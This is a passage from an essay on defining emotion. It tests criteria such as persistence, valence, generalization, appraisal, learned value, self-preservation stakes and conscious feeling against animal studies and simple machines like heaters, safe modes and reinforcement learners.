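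Deakin, Mendl and colleagues (2018), in *State-dependent judgement bias in Drosophila*, developed a version for fruit flies. Groups of flies smelled one odour for a minute while receiving electric shocks, then another for a minute with access to sugar. The experimenters then shook 15 vials of flies for a minute and left another 15 undisturbed. The flies in each vial then had two minutes to choose between plain air and one of three smells: the sugar odour, the shock odour or an equal blend of the two. In earlier insect tests, a failure to respond could count as a negative judgement, so a tired insect could look pessimistic. In this test, the flies had to move to choose either option.

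Shaken flies approached the blend less often than undisturbed flies, by 19 percentage points (p = 0.025). They also approached the sugar odour 16 points less often, which was just short of significance (p = 0.06). The difference for the shock odour was 10 points and not significant. The reported interaction between treatment and smell (F = 3.93) fits these three differences only if the shaken flies approached the shock odour *more* often.

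This makes pessimism a doubtful explanation. A pessimistic fly should avoid the shock odour at least as much as a calm one does. From the reported averages, undisturbed flies approached the sugar odour about 46 points more often than the shock odour, and shaken flies only about 20 points more often. The shaken flies distinguished less between the two odours, as they would if shaking had weakened their memory or sense of smell.

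Deakin and colleagues consider memory loss unlikely because shaken flies still preferred the sugar odour more than untrained flies did, and the shaking was slower than the kind that causes mild brain injury in flies. These are good reasons to think the memory survived, but it could still have been weaker. Deakin and colleagues also found that flies treated the blend much like the sugar odour rather than as a midpoint between the two odours, and they recommend testing a range of blends.

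A range of blends would separate the two explanations. Let x be the share of the sugar odour in the blend, and suppose that the proportion of flies that approach is

1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − c)))

where c is the blend that half the flies approach and k is how sharply they discriminate. Pessimism raises c, and poor discrimination lowers k. With invented values of k = 10 and c = 0.4, 73% of flies approach an equal blend and 2% approach the pure shock odour. Raising c to 0.5 lowers these figures to 50% and under 1%. Lowering k to 4 instead gives 60% and 17%. Both changes reduce approach to the equal blend, so that result alone can't tell them apart, but they have opposite effects on approach to the shock odour.

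Even a true bias would not have to be emotional. Paul and Mendl point out that a lasting response is useful where threats cluster in time, since one bad event then makes another more likely. In that case, a cautious reading of an ambiguous cue is a good estimate of the danger, and an engineer would build the store into the burglar alarm for the same reason.

The condition may also exclude narrow emotions. Disgust at a mouldy peach, for instance, may affect only how a person responds to that peach. Generalization also depends partly on persistence, since a state that has ended can't influence the response to the next stimulus. Anderson and Adolphs describe generalization as one consequence of persistence, but persistence alone does not guarantee it. Activity in the eye's integrator persists without affecting how a person judges anything.

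### Many causes and many effects

Anderson and Adolphs add two aspects of generalization. Many different stimuli can cause the same emotional state, and the state has many effects at once. A snake, a fall and a letter from the bank can all cause fear, and fear changes heart rate, hormones, attention and memory as well as behaviour.

A spacecraft's safe mode has the same structure. A low battery, a computer error or a loss of orientation can each trigger it. The craft then turns its solar panels towards the Sun, switches off its instruments, abandons its schedule and waits for instructions over a simple radio link. The mode is persistent, because it typically lasts until controllers on Earth end it, even if the original fault has gone. It is not graded, because a minor fault and a serious one produce the same mode. It also has no opposite, because nothing puts the craft into an especially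 good mode.

It would not be hard to make the state affect several subsystems and change the response to unrelated events. A leaky store with a time constant of 10 hours could replace the switch, with a sensor glitch adding 1 and a battery fault adding 4. The cameras are off whenever the store is above 2, and the transmitter runs at half power above 3. For each unit in the store, the onboard heaters let the equipment run 1 °C colder to save power. After a battery fault, the transmitter takes 2.9 hours to return to full power and the cameras stay off for 6.9 hours. If a sensor glitch occurs one hour after the battery fault, the store rises to 4.6 and the cameras stay off for 8.4 hours after the glitch. The same glitch on an ordinary day would not turn them off, so the earlier fault has changed the response to an unrelated event.

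The mode gains an opposite if each hour of surplus power subtracts 0.5 from the store and the craft takes on extra observations when the total falls below −1. One stored number and a few rules then give the craft a graded, persistent state with many causes, many effects, and a good and a bad direction.

One tests whether a state has many effects by changing it directly and seeing whether the effects change together. Anderson and Adolphs illustrate this test with the fly's body clock. They cite a small group of fruit fly neurons that passes it, because activating or inhibiting them raised or lowered several aggressive behaviours in parallel. Safe mode passes too, since an engineer can trigger it by command when there is no fault and watch every subsystem respond.

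Requiring a state to have many causes could also exclude an accepted emotional state. The mating state that Liu and colleagues found in female mice depended on contact with a male and on the female's hormones. Having so few causes hardly seems a reason to call the state unemotional.

### Control of other controllers

A heater's register acts directly on the heat supply, whereas emotions seem to work more indirectly, by changing how other processes respond. A frightened person still walks, listens and breathes, but faster or more alertly. This suggests requiring the state to change the gains, targets or priorities of processes that themselves regulate something.

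Hunger in flies is a clear case of a change in gain. It raises the activity of certain dopamine neurons, which makes sugar-sensing neurons respond more strongly to the same sugar. In humans, the evidence comes from tasks in which distracting information conflicts with the correct response. People usually handle such a conflict better just after another one. *Conflict adaptation is predicted by the cognitive, but not the affective alexithymia dimension* reviews experiments by van Steenbergen and colleagues in which this improvement was reliable after a negative mood or an unexpected loss of money, but absent after a positive mood or an unexpected reward. A bad mood seems to change the settings of a separate control process.

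Autopilots have done this for decades through gain scheduling. The force that a deflected elevator or rudder produces grows with the square of the airspeed, so at twice the speed the same deflection produces four times the force. An autopilot with fixed gains would be sluggish at low speed or unstable at high speed. Engineers therefore reduce the gains as airspeed rises, to roughly a quarter at twice the speed. One measured quantity thus adjusts the control of pitch, roll and yaw together. If the autopilot used a smoothed airspeed, the adjustment would also persist after a gust.

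One controller can also set another's target. In many heating systems, a room controller sets the target temperature for the radiator water, and a second controller adjusts the boiler to reach it. William Powers applied this idea to the mind in perceptual control theory, which explains behaviour by a hierarchy of control loops. For example, in *Foundations and Extensions for the Extended Model*, which concerns how people regulate their emotions, a person's goal of having good relationships at work leads to the lower-level goal of controlling their frustration.

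Powers (2007) proposes in *On emotions and PCT* that emotion arises from an error in a high-level loop. The error changes the targets of lower loops along two branches, one leading to the muscles and the other to the glands and organs that prepare the body for action. If the action goes ahead, it uses up the preparation. But if something prevents the action, the body remains prepared, and we experience the mismatch as an unpleasant emotion. This can happen, for example, to a driver stuck in traffic on the way to the airport.

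Powers's account explains why frustration lasts, but nothing in it excludes machines. He says that emotion lies on a continuum with the small bodily adjustments that accompany any action, and he thinks we use emotion words only when the error is large enough and important enough to us. On his view, a two-level heating system differs from a frustrated driver mainly in complexity.

To test this condition, an experimenter has to distinguish a change in gain from an addition to the output. Suppose three disturbances of increasing size normally produce responses of 1, 2 and 4. If a state only adds to the output, the responses might become 2, 3 and 5. If it raises the gain by half, they become 1.5, 3 and 6. The middle disturbance alone would give 3 in both cases, so it could not tell them apart. The condition might exclude quiet emotions such as contentment or nostalgia, whose effects on other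 processes may be too small to measure.

### Feeling as a rate of progress

The best-known theory of emotion as control of other controllers is by the psychologists Carver and Scheier (1990), in *Origins and Functions of Positive and Negative Affect*. Its first part is ordinary feedback. A person compares the present situation with a goal and acts to reduce the difference. But the size of the difference doesn't explain how people feel, since someone at the start of a long project can be cheerful and someone near the end can be miserable. What matters, they argue, is the pace. A second loop monitors how fast the first one is reducing the difference and compares this with the pace the person requires. The error in this second loop is the feeling:

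feeling = actual rate of progress − required rate of progress

Suppose two students each need to write 1,000 words a day. Anna wrote 1,200 today, so her feeling is +200, and Ben wrote 700, so his is −300. Anna feels better even though she has 8,800 words left and Ben has only 2,000.

When a person faces a threat, progress means getting away from it. Escaping faster than necessary brings relief, and escaping too slowly brings fear, so avoidance, like approach, can produce both good and bad feelings. *Cybernetic Control Processes and the Self-Regulation of Behavior*, a chapter on the theory, presents this as one of the theory's two distinctive predictions. The other is that a person who feels good will ease off, or "coast". Feelings thus help to set priorities, since bad ones prompt more effort and good ones free some effort for other goals.

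In control theory, the feeling is a derivative quantity because it depends on how fast the distance to the goal is changing. But the loop that uses it works like cruise control, which speeds the car up when it is too slow and eases off when it is too fast, regardless of how far away the destination is. The loop also differs from gain scheduling because slow progress is bad by the standard of the goal, whereas a high airspeed is neither good nor bad for an autopilot.

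The theory predicts that a bad feeling shrinks exponentially towards zero if effort rises in proportion to how slow progress is and more effort speeds progress. Good feelings fade in the same way as the person coasts. A feeling should last only when more effort can't restore the pace, as in grief, where no effort brings the dead person back. It should then last until the person gives up the goal or requires less progress. Powers reaches a similar conclusion by a different route.

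One objection to the theory is that the required pace is hard to specify. In Carver and Scheier's book *On the Self-Regulation of Behavior*, it can come from a deadline, from comparison with other people or from a personal timetable, as long as the person has adopted it. This flexibility is realistic, but it lets a defender explain almost any feeling afterwards by choosing a suitable pace. To test the theory properly, an experimenter has to fix the pace in advance, for example by giving people a deadline and paying them to meet it.

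The evidence on coasting is mixed. Many of the relevant experiments use a task in which people see pairs of letters and give a special response when an A is followed by an X. Someone who prepares for the X after seeing an A makes more mistakes when a Y appears instead. *The Effects of Arousal and Approach Motivated Positive Affect on Cognitive Control* describes three studies in which positive feelings reduced these mistakes, suggesting less preparation, and one by Chiew and Braver in which positive feelings increased them. *How Positive Affect Modulates Proactive Control* offers a partial explanation, which is that calm good moods reduced preparation while excited ones seemed to increase it. A good mood from looking at pleasant pictures has nothing to do with progress, so these experiments test coasting only indirectly.

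Some feelings don't seem to involve progress toward a goal. The smell of a blocked drain is unpleasant at once, whatever one is trying to achieve. A defender of the theory can suppose that everyone has a standing goal of avoiding foul smells, but if defenders can keep adding goals like this, the theory can explain anything.

It is also unclear whether the standard should be the pace a person needs or the pace she expects. *Mastering uncertainty*, an article on why people enjoy video games, takes the second view and argues that we feel good when we reduce our prediction errors faster than expected. A patient who recovers exactly as slowly as she expected, but too slowly to keep her job, should feel bad on Carver and Scheier's account and neutral on the account in *Mastering uncertainty*.

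The main problem with using a rate comparison to exclude machines is that it is easy to build. A video player that takes 5 seconds to download 4 seconds of film is progressing at 0.8 of the required rate. If it has 20 seconds of film in reserve, the reserve will run out in 100 seconds. Many players respond by lowering the picture quality, and raise it again when downloads run ahead. The reserve stores the accumulated difference between the actual and required rates, so the player has a graded and persistent record of how well it is doing, which it uses to change the target for picture quality. *Grounding Context in Embodied Cognitive Robotics* describes a robot architecture with a similar comparison and calls the result emotion. Faster progress than expected keeps the robot on its task, and slower progress can make it switch to another.

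A still more demanding version requires the system to revise its goals and methods. Jin (2026), in *Emotions are Recognized Patterns of Cognitive Operations in Closed Control Loops*, identifies particular emotions with changes to a control loop. Nervousness is the search for a new action when the old one has failed, and relief is finding one that works. Sadness is settling for a lower target, and grief is giving up the goal. Jin contrasts this with homeostasis, which keeps conditions such as body temperature steady and may adjust its targets but doesn't learn new actions.

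This excludes a thermostat but little software. A program that can't connect to a server may try other routes, settle for a slower connection and finally give up, which would count as nervousness, sadness and grief on Jin's list. Jin adds that the system must recognise these patterns, but a log file with a label for each stage seems to be enough. The paper reports no experiments, so its list of emotions rests on how well the labels fit.

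### All four properties together

Each of these conditions lets in some simple machine, but all of Anderson and Adolphs's properties together might still exclude machines that pass one or two. The combination does exclude a good deal:

| System | Graded | Persistent | Valence | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone in the sun | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Heater's register | Yes | Yes | Opposed responses only | No |
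| Eye-position integrator | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Burglar alarm with a store | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ordinary safe mode | No | Yes | Bad direction only | Yes |
| Graded safe mode | Yes | Yes | Yes, by its own scale | Yes |
| Hunger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hunger is the most awkward case because it meets all four conditions, but most people would not call it an emotion. It comes in degrees, lasts long after the last missed meal, is unpleasant and changes how an animal responds to tastes, smells and risks. Anderson and Adolphs mention that it is sometimes called a "homeostatic emotion". Tiredness raises the same problem. Counting both as emotions would preserve the four conditions but make the category broader than most people have in mind.

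The combined test is still stronger evidence than the first two properties alone. In the illustration, a state with those two properties had a 0.22 probability of being emotional. Suppose that 80% of the emotional states that passed also show valence and generalization, but only 20% of the controllers do. The likelihood ratio is then 4, and the probability rises to 0.53. For the probability to reach 0.8, only about 6% of the controllers could pass. The rate may be that low for narrow controllers, such as those for eye position and steering, but not if states like hunger are common among the alternatives.

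The systems that pass differ from those that fail in degree. An engineer can turn the heater into the graded safe mode by adding sensors, connecting the store to more outputs and letting some events subtract from the total, none of which introduces a new kind of component. Anderson and Adolphs think something similar may have happened in evolution, with the properties of emotion coming from separate neural modules, some of which also serve non-emotional processes.

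A difference of degree can still matter. A city differs from a village mainly in size, but we have good reasons to distinguish them. Finding all four properties in one state of an animal also suggests that the state has a broad role in the animal's life, since nobody arranged for them to occur together. If a machine's designer had read the 2014 article, finding the properties in the machine would show only that the designer had followed the article.

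Valence is the only property that might mark a difference in kind. The graded safe mode has a scale from bad to good, but a condition counts as bad only because its engineers listed it as a fault. If they had listed a full battery as a fault and a dead one as a success, the store would work the same way.

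## Adding conditions on what the state responds to and for whom

A mouse's fear of an owl seems to differ from the graded safe mode, because the owl would be bad for the mouse whether or not anyone had listed it as a fault. Several conditions are meant to capture this difference. They require that the state responds to what an event means, that the animal can learn what is worth having, that its own survival is at stake, or that it consciously feels something. Each is subject to the same test as the conditions on how widely a state acts.

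### What an event means

An appraisal is an assessment of what an event means for the person or animal it affects. Bad news in a quiet phone call upsets most people more than a much louder lorry horn does. Appraisal, as a condition on a state, has two parts. The state's intensity should follow the event's significance rather than its physical strength, and the state should end when the system learns that the danger is over.

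The second part seems to conflict with persistence, but an animal can have good reason to stay afraid when it can no longer see a threat. Suppose that a predator has gone out of sight, that such predators leave at a random moment, after 60 seconds on average, and that the animal gets no further information. If the probability that the predator is nearby was p at the start, then t seconds later it is

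p × e^(−t/60)

Suppose also that feeding near a predator does the animal ten times as much harm as the food does it good. The animal should then resume feeding when the probability falls below 0.1. This takes 60 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) = 97 seconds if the probability starts at 0.5, and 132 seconds if it starts at 0.9.

This is the leaky integrator's duration rule, with a probability in place of the amount in the store. Someone who recorded only when the animal resumed feeding could not tell whether it was estimating a probability or draining a store. Both descriptions might be true, since a leaky store with the right time constant is a cheap way of keeping track of the probability. The difference appears when the animal learns something:

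| What happens after the predator goes out of sight | Feeding resumes, starting from 0.5 | Feeding resumes, starting from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97 s | 132 s |
| The animal is hungrier, so food is worth twice as much | 55 s | 90 s |
| A nearby predator would make a noise about once a minute, and the animal hears none | 55 s | 82 s |
| The animal sees the predator leave | At once | At once |

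A plain leaky integrator takes 97 or 132 seconds in every row. The clearest test is to let the animal see the predator leave. If it goes on hiding for two more minutes, it is probably not using that information. Another test is to raise animals where predators leave after 20 seconds on average. An animal that estimates probabilities should then hide for 32 or 44 seconds, whereas one with a fixed leaky integrator would hide for as long as before.

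The burglar alarm with a leaky store needs only small changes to meet these conditions. It can give double weight to a rattling window when nobody is at home, so that its response depends on the circumstances as well as the loudness of the rattle. If the camera recognises a resident who had forgotten her keys, the alarm can empty the store at once.

A stricter version of the condition also requires the system to use indirect information. In The Transmitter's *Why emotion research is stuck*, a neuroscientist recalls fearing a bully in high school. Walking past the bully's house made the neuroscientist anxious, although nothing bad had happened there, but seeing him in class with a teacher present did not cause the same dread. The neuroscientist's laboratory studied this kind of inference in rodents using sensory preconditioning. The animals first learn that two neutral stimuli go together,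 then that one of them predicts something unpleasant. They also respond to the other stimulus as a threat, although it never occurred with anything unpleasant.

The same method could test whether fear ends by inference. An experimenter would repeatedly play a tone just before a light, then use the light alone to signal that a model predator is about to leave. If the tone then shortens the animal's hiding, but has no such effect on animals that heard the tone and saw the light at unrelated times, the animal has worked out that it is safe. This result would rule out the burglar alarm, which responds only to the cues its designers gave it, but not a short program that stores "tone goes with light" and "light goes with safety" and looks up one after the other.

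Requiring appraisal may also exclude too much. Some researchers would not call the unpleasant experience after a puff of air to the eye an emotion, because it needs no interpretation of the situation. They contrast it with fear of a tiger, which doesn't arise when the tiger is in a cage. The Transmitter's *Emotion research has a communication conundrum* (2025), which describes this dispute, points out that researchers don't apply such a strict standard to perception. A bright flash looks like a bright flash in any context, yet seeing it still counts as perception.

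Significance alone does not single out emotion either. Adolphs and Andler point out that all adaptations concern what is relevant to an organism, so relevance can't distinguish emotion from memory or attention. They add Herbert Simon's idea that emotions interrupt what an organism is doing. When a grazing antelope sees a lion, fear takes control because continuing to graze would be dangerous. But interruption is also routine in computers, where a key press can make the processor suspend one task to handle another, and contentment and long-lasting sadness interrupt very little.

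### Fear that survives the belief that one is safe

Some people who stand on the glass floor of a tower are terrified even though they know that the glass will hold and would bet a great deal of money on it. Philosophers call such emotions recalcitrant. This terror is clearly an emotion, so an emotion need not end when a person learns that there is no danger.

At the zoo, Darwin put his face close to the thick glass in front of a puff adder, determined not to move if it struck, but when it did he jumped back a yard or two. His jump was so quick that it could be called a reflex. Terror on a glass floor can last for many minutes, so it is a harder case for the appraisal condition.

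One reply is that the visitor's fear responds to an appraisal other than her considered belief. It looks to her as if she is about to fall, and her fear follows what she sees. LeDoux (2022), in *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, proposes separate brain pathways that would allow this. One carries information about a threat to the amygdala, which controls defensive behaviour and bodily changes without consciousness. Another carries it to the cortex, where it contributes to conscious fear. On his account, the visitor's conscious fear can still conflict with what she believes, because bodily arousal becomes part of the brain's model of the situation. The reply is plausible, but it makes the condition harder to test. Whenever fear outlasts a belief in safety, a defender can suppose that a hidden appraisal of danger remains.

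Another reply treats recalcitrant fear as a malfunction. On this view, the condition concerns what the state is supposed to do, so an emotion that fails to respond to good news may still be an emotion, just as a heart that fails to pump is still a heart. The Transmitter's article on inference describes a person with post-traumatic stress disorder who is frightened by fireworks because their model of the world doesn't include the fact that a local fair is safe. But nothing seems to be wrong with the visitor on the glass floor, since a healthy fear of heights is useful on cliffs.

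The most promising reply weakens the condition to require only that information affect the state at least gradually. Most people on a glass floor relax after a while, and exposure therapy relies on fear fading when people meet what they fear and nothing bad happens. A leaky store would also empty during this time, so a comparison is needed. One group of visitors spends 20 minutes on the glass and another spends 20 minutes in the café, and then both step onto the glass again. If the first group is less afraid than the second, the fear has responded to evidence of safety and not merely to the passage of time.

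In this weaker form, revision by information is evidence of emotion but not a requirement. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80% of emotional states with Anderson and Adolphs's four properties also respond to news of safety, and that 30% of controllers with those properties do. The probability of emotion then rises from 0.53, based on the four properties alone, to 0.75. The true gain is probably smaller, because a controller sophisticated enough to change its responses to unrelated events is also more likely to have a way of being reset.

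### Learned value

The burglar alarm's designers decided what counts as dangerous. Animals can also learn for themselves what is worth seeking or avoiding, and some researchers include this ability in the definition of emotion.

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls defines emotions as "states elicited by rewards and punishers". A reward is anything an animal will work for, and a punisher is anything it will work to escape or avoid. The animal must be capable of instrumental learning, which means learning to perform an arbitrary action because of its outcome. Paul and Mendl explain that this excludes a single cell that swims up a chemical gradient towards food, because its response is automatic rather than learned. On Rolls's definition, therefore, neither the bacterium with its methylation memory nor the heater has emotions.

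The definition also distinguishes emotions by what happens to the reward or punisher. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls (2025) says that receiving a reward can produce happiness, and a punisher can produce fear. Losing a reward produces anger or frustration if one can do something about it, and sadness if one can't. The end or absence of an expected punisher produces relief. Rolls estimates that genes specify about 100 unlearned rewards and punishers, such as a sweet taste or pain. The intensity of the emotion varies continuously with that of the reward or punisher, so the scheme includes graded intensity. Rolls also separates emotion from motivation, which is the state of working for an anticipated reward, so hunger is a motivational state and the pleasure of eating is an emotional one.

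Showing that an animal has learned instrumentally can be difficult. A pigeon that pecks a lit key before food arrives may look as if it is working for the food, but pigeons also peck keys that merely predict food, out of something like a feeding reflex. In one experiment, four-day-old chicks had to walk away from food to get it, and most of them failed. Training opposite actions gives better evidence. Guinea pigs learned to turn their heads left or right at the sound of a buzzer, depending on which direction brought a reward, and they reversed when the experimenters reversed the rule. A built-in response to the buzzer could not explain why they learned both turns.

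Rolls has since narrowed the definition to exclude habits. A new action depends on the value of its goal, so an animal that has just eaten its fill of a food won't perform the action to get more. After long practice the action becomes automatic, and the animal performs it even when it no longer wants the food. Rolls argues that no emotional state is then needed between stimulus and response, and notes that people show few signs of emotion, such as a raised heart rate, when they perform habits.

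Rolls applies the same reasoning to a rat that freezes at a tone it has learned to associate with a shock. The tone can trigger freezing directly, so Rolls thinks this is a poor model of human emotion. One piece of evidence is that damage to the human amygdala impairs some learned responses of this kind but leaves most emotional feelings almost unchanged. But the narrower definition excludes the freezing rat, which many researchers regard as a standard example of fear. The definition also fits grief poorly, because no action can bring the person back. Rolls can answer that grief comes from losing someone for whom the bereaved person would have done a great deal, but then the goal no longer controls any present behaviour.

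The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine connect emotion with goal-directed learning. An animal that presses a lever out of habit has learned only that pressing is worthwhile, while a goal-directed animal also knows what the lever delivers. To test for this knowledge, Colwill and Rescorla taught rats that pressing a lever produced one food, such as sugar solution, and pulling a chain produced another, such as pellets. They then paired one of the foods with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. In a later test, the rats performed the action that had produced that food much less often but did not cut back on the other, so they must have known which action led to which food.

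Balleine (1992) trained rats that were not hungry to press a lever for a food they had never eaten before. He then made some of them hungry and let them press the lever without giving them any food. Surprisingly, the hungry rats pressed no more than the others. Rats that had already eaten the food while hungry did press more when hungry. It seems that a rat has to taste the food while hungry to learn that hunger makes it worth more.

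Dickinson and Balleine suggest that emotion provides this lesson. Older systems in the brain respond to food according to the body's needs, but the system that plans actions has no direct access to those needs. When a hungry rat eats, it has a pleasant experience, from which the planning system learns that the food is valuable. They think this experience is conscious. Paul and Mendl set consciousness aside and treat the theory as a prescriptive definition of emotions as states that mediate goal-directed learning. Many mammals and birds would probably meet this definition, but when Paul and Mendl wrote their review, nobody had replicated the revaluation experiments in any animal other than the rat.

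A reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it a numerical reward, meets Rolls's original requirement for learning easily. Suppose that such a program can press a lever for sugar solution or pull a chain for pellets, and that each food gives a reward of 1. It stores one value for each action, starting at 0, and after each attempt it computes

new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

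After 50 attempts at each action, both values are above 0.99. The program has learned these arbitrary actions from their results and would learn the opposite ones just as easily. The term in brackets is a prediction error that matches Rolls's categories. If the prediction is 1 and the result is 0, the error is −1, which corresponds to frustration or sadness. If the prediction is −1 and the result is 0, the error is +1, which corresponds to relief. A decaying sum of these errors, as in the happiness equation, would make the state persist.

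This program fails Colwill and Rescorla's test. Suppose the sugar solution becomes worthless, and the program must then choose between the lever and the chain without further rewards. It has stored nothing about which food the lever delivers, so the value it assigns to the lever stays as high as the chain's. The program therefore has only a habit by Rolls's newer definition.

A second program passes by storing two small tables, one listing what each action delivers and the other what each food is worth. It values an action by multiplying the two entries, so if the worth of sugar solution drops from 1 to 0, the program's value for the lever drops to 0 at once. The program also reproduces Balleine's result if the second table has separate entries for "hungry" and "full" and the program updates each entry only when it receives the food in that state.

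Learned value is therefore something a heater lacks but other machines can have. The definition requires only that the learner will work for its reward, and the program does, even if someone could object that it does not really want the reward. There still seems to be no reason why the number should matter to the program. If a programmer reversed the sign of every reward, the program would pursue the opposite outcome just as hard.

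### Stakes for the system itself

A thermostat regulates the temperature of a room but is no worse off if the room freezes. An animal regulates its own temperature, water and energy, and dies if it fails. This difference suggests requiring that the state track something the system needs in order to continue existing.

In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio based a proposal for intelligent machines on such stakes. They argued that a machine should have its own goal of preserving itself. They suggested building robots from soft materials that can sense and suffer damage, and having them regulate their own condition as organisms do. They thought such a machine might acquire an equivalent of feeling and a reason to care about what it does. The Human Affectome, a framework by more than 170 researchers, also starts from survival. According to a contributor to The Transmitter's 2025 article, the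 framework's first assumption is that emotions and related states exist to keep the organism viable.

A hypothetical cleaning robot manages its own battery. It uses 1% of its charge per minute, it has 25% left, and the charger is 10 minutes away, so it can clean for another 15 minutes. Then somebody closes a door, and the only other route takes 20 minutes. The robot now has 5 minutes to spare and becomes more cautious, for example by avoiding carpets that slow it down. If somebody opens the door again, the robot becomes less cautious. Its state depends on what the closed door means for its battery, ends when the danger is over, and concerns the robot's own ability to function.

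But the robot loses little by running out of charge. Its owner can recharge it a month later, and it will carry on with its map intact. An animal that runs out of energy cannot start again. An engineer could make the robot's situation more like the animal's by keeping the map in memory that needs constant power. An empty battery would then erase everything the robot had learned, although its control program would be the same as before.

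Simpler machines also meet the condition. Heat can damage a laptop's processor, so the laptop runs its fan faster as the processor gets hotter, and slows the processor down if that isn't enough. The fan keeps running after a demanding program closes, and runs longer if the program was more demanding. This response is graded and persistent, and it protects the laptop itself. Bacteria also meet the condition and, unlike laptops, can die. But LeDoux denies that bacteria "tumble" away from harmful molecules out of fear. In his view, the ability to detect danger and respond to it may be as old as life, while fear is much more recent.

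Many ordinary emotions are not about one's own survival. Parents fear for their children, football supporters despair at a lost final, and readers cry over fictional characters. People in despair may even want to die. One could widen the condition to include anything that matters to the person, but "matters to" seems to mean little more than "can cause an emotion in".

Another possible condition concerns the state's origin. Adolphs and Andler say that we cannot know what an emotion is for without some account of how it arose, whether through evolution, learning or engineering. A rat's fear of a tone in a laboratory does nothing for its survival there, but it counts as fear because the same state helped its ancestors survive. Adolphs and Andler accept that if an exact duplicate of a person came into existence by chance, it would at first have no emotions, because it would have no past.

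Scarantino objected that this conflicts with Adolphs and Andler's method of inferring emotions from what an organism can do now, since the duplicate could do everything the person can. They replied that history is needed to distinguish a function from a malfunction, and that the duplicate could soon acquire a history by interacting with the world.

The origin of a machine's state can show whom the state serves. The heater's register exists for the residents' comfort, and the cleaning robot protects its battery because customers want clean floors. But a state can serve a creature's own interests even if others shaped it for theirs. Farmers have bred sheep for their own benefit for thousands of years, and a sheep's fear of a dog is still the sheep's own. The robot's origin therefore doesn't show that it has no stakes of its own.

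An experimenter can test what a state protects by making two goals conflict. For example, the last strip of floor might be so far away that the robot can't clean it and still get back to the charger. If the robot always finishes the floor, its battery mattered only as a means to cleaning. Results from animals need careful interpretation, however, because a worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, and a bee's attack on an intruder is not obviously less emotional than a wasp's.

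### Conscious feeling

The most natural reason to deny that the heater has emotions is that it feels nothing, and LeDoux treats feeling as the deciding condition. After decades of studying how rats learn to freeze at a tone, he came to think that researchers, himself included, had caused confusion by calling the circuits responsible "fear circuits". He now calls them "defensive survival circuits" and defines fear as a subjective experience that occurs in a significant situation and is shaped by memory, culture and the person's own story.

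LeDoux's evidence comes mainly from people. Threatening images shown too briefly for people to notice can activate the amygdala and cause bodily reactions, but the people report no fear. The same happens in patients with blindsight, who respond to things they say they can't see. Some people with damage to the amygdala still have emotional experiences under some conditions. Defensive reactions and conscious fear can therefore each occur without the other. LeDoux concludes that conscious fear arises when the brain interprets a situation as dangerous. People can also fear a medical diagnosis or losing a job, which no inborn circuit for predators could explain.

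If we assume that heaters, stones and laptops feel nothing, this condition excludes them and keeps human fear and happiness, as expected. It also makes persistence and graded intensity irrelevant to whether a state is an emotion. A faint pang of envy that lasts half a second qualifies if the person feels it, while a register that holds its total all winter does not. The two properties could at most describe how strong an emotion is and how long it lasts.

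They might still provide indirect evidence of feeling. Another contributor to The Transmitter's 2025 article describes a study by Kauvar and colleagues that recorded activity across the brains of mice and neurosurgical patients after puffs of air to the eye. A quick response to the puff was followed by a slower one, and in the patients the duration of the slower response matched how uncomfortable they said they were. Persistence therefore tracked the intensity of a feeling in people who could report it. Drawing the same conclusion about the mice requires assuming that mice feel discomfort. The match in patients does not support this assumption, because a system without feelings could have the same kind of slow response.

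Conscious feeling is also hard to use as a test. LeDoux relies on verbal report, which excludes animals, newborn babies and, as *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* points out, adults who have lost their speech through brain damage. LeDoux doesn't deny that such beings are conscious, and he thinks some animals probably are. But a reviewer of his book *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human* sees a stronger implication in it. If someone must have the word "fear" to feel fear, then animals and infants can feel aroused but not afraid, which seems implausible for a screaming one-year-old.

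Experimenters could instead teach animals to report without words. Pharmacologists have trained rats to press one lever after being injected with a drug that causes anxiety and another after being injected with salt water. A rat that later presses the first lever after meeting a cat seems to be reporting that it feels as it did on the drug. This is better evidence than freezing, because the rat is responding to its own state and not just to the cat. But a heater that displays the total in its register also reports its own state. In both cases, the report shows that the system can detect an internal state, but not whether that state feels like anything.

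Even a perfect test for feeling would not identify emotions. Adolphs and Andler point out that pain and hunger are felt, are pleasant or unpleasant, and motivate behaviour. Toothache has all these properties and is also persistent and graded, so something other than feeling must distinguish it from fear. For LeDoux, the difference is how the brain interprets the situation, which reintroduces appraisal as a criterion.

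Feeling may not be necessary either. In one study, people saw emotional faces too briefly to be aware of them, and the faces changed how much of a pleasant drink they consumed. Some researchers count this as an unconscious emotion, but LeDoux would call it an effect of survival circuits. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* (Paul, Sher and colleagues, 2020) describes a view that most researchers on human emotion accept in some form. On this view, an emotion consists of loosely coordinated changes in feeling, thinking, readiness to act, expression and the body, so each component can change partly independently of the others.

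### Accepting a minimal form of emotion

As one machine after another meets the proposed conditions, one could conclude that emotion comes in degrees and that the heater has a very small amount of it, so it was never a counterexample. The computer scientist John McCarthy made a similar claim about beliefs in 1979, when he argued that even a thermostat can be said to believe that the room is too cold. He admitted that nobody needs to talk this way to understand thermostats, but thought that such a simple case clarifies what we mean when we ascribe beliefs to anything.

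The view has advantages. It doesn't need a sharp boundary, and none of the conditions on scope, appraisal, learning or self-preservation has provided one. It fits evolution, because the ancestors of mice presumably acquired the components of fear gradually, with no first generation that suddenly had emotions. It has precedents in science. Physicists once judged temperature by what feels warm, and they now assign a temperature to gas between the stars, which nobody could touch. Holding that the heater has a minimal emotion also doesn't commit anyone to thinking that it feels anything or that we owe it any consideration.

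Physicists can say how much hotter one thing is than another, but defenders of minimal emotion have no agreed way to say how much more emotional a mouse is than a heater. Persistence and graded intensity can't supply a scale, since the value in a heater's register may last longer than a mouse's fear and vary over a wider range. A scale would have to include things like how many processes the state affects, whether new information can change it, and whether the system has anything to lose. Opponents of minimal emotion use these conditions to exclude the heater.

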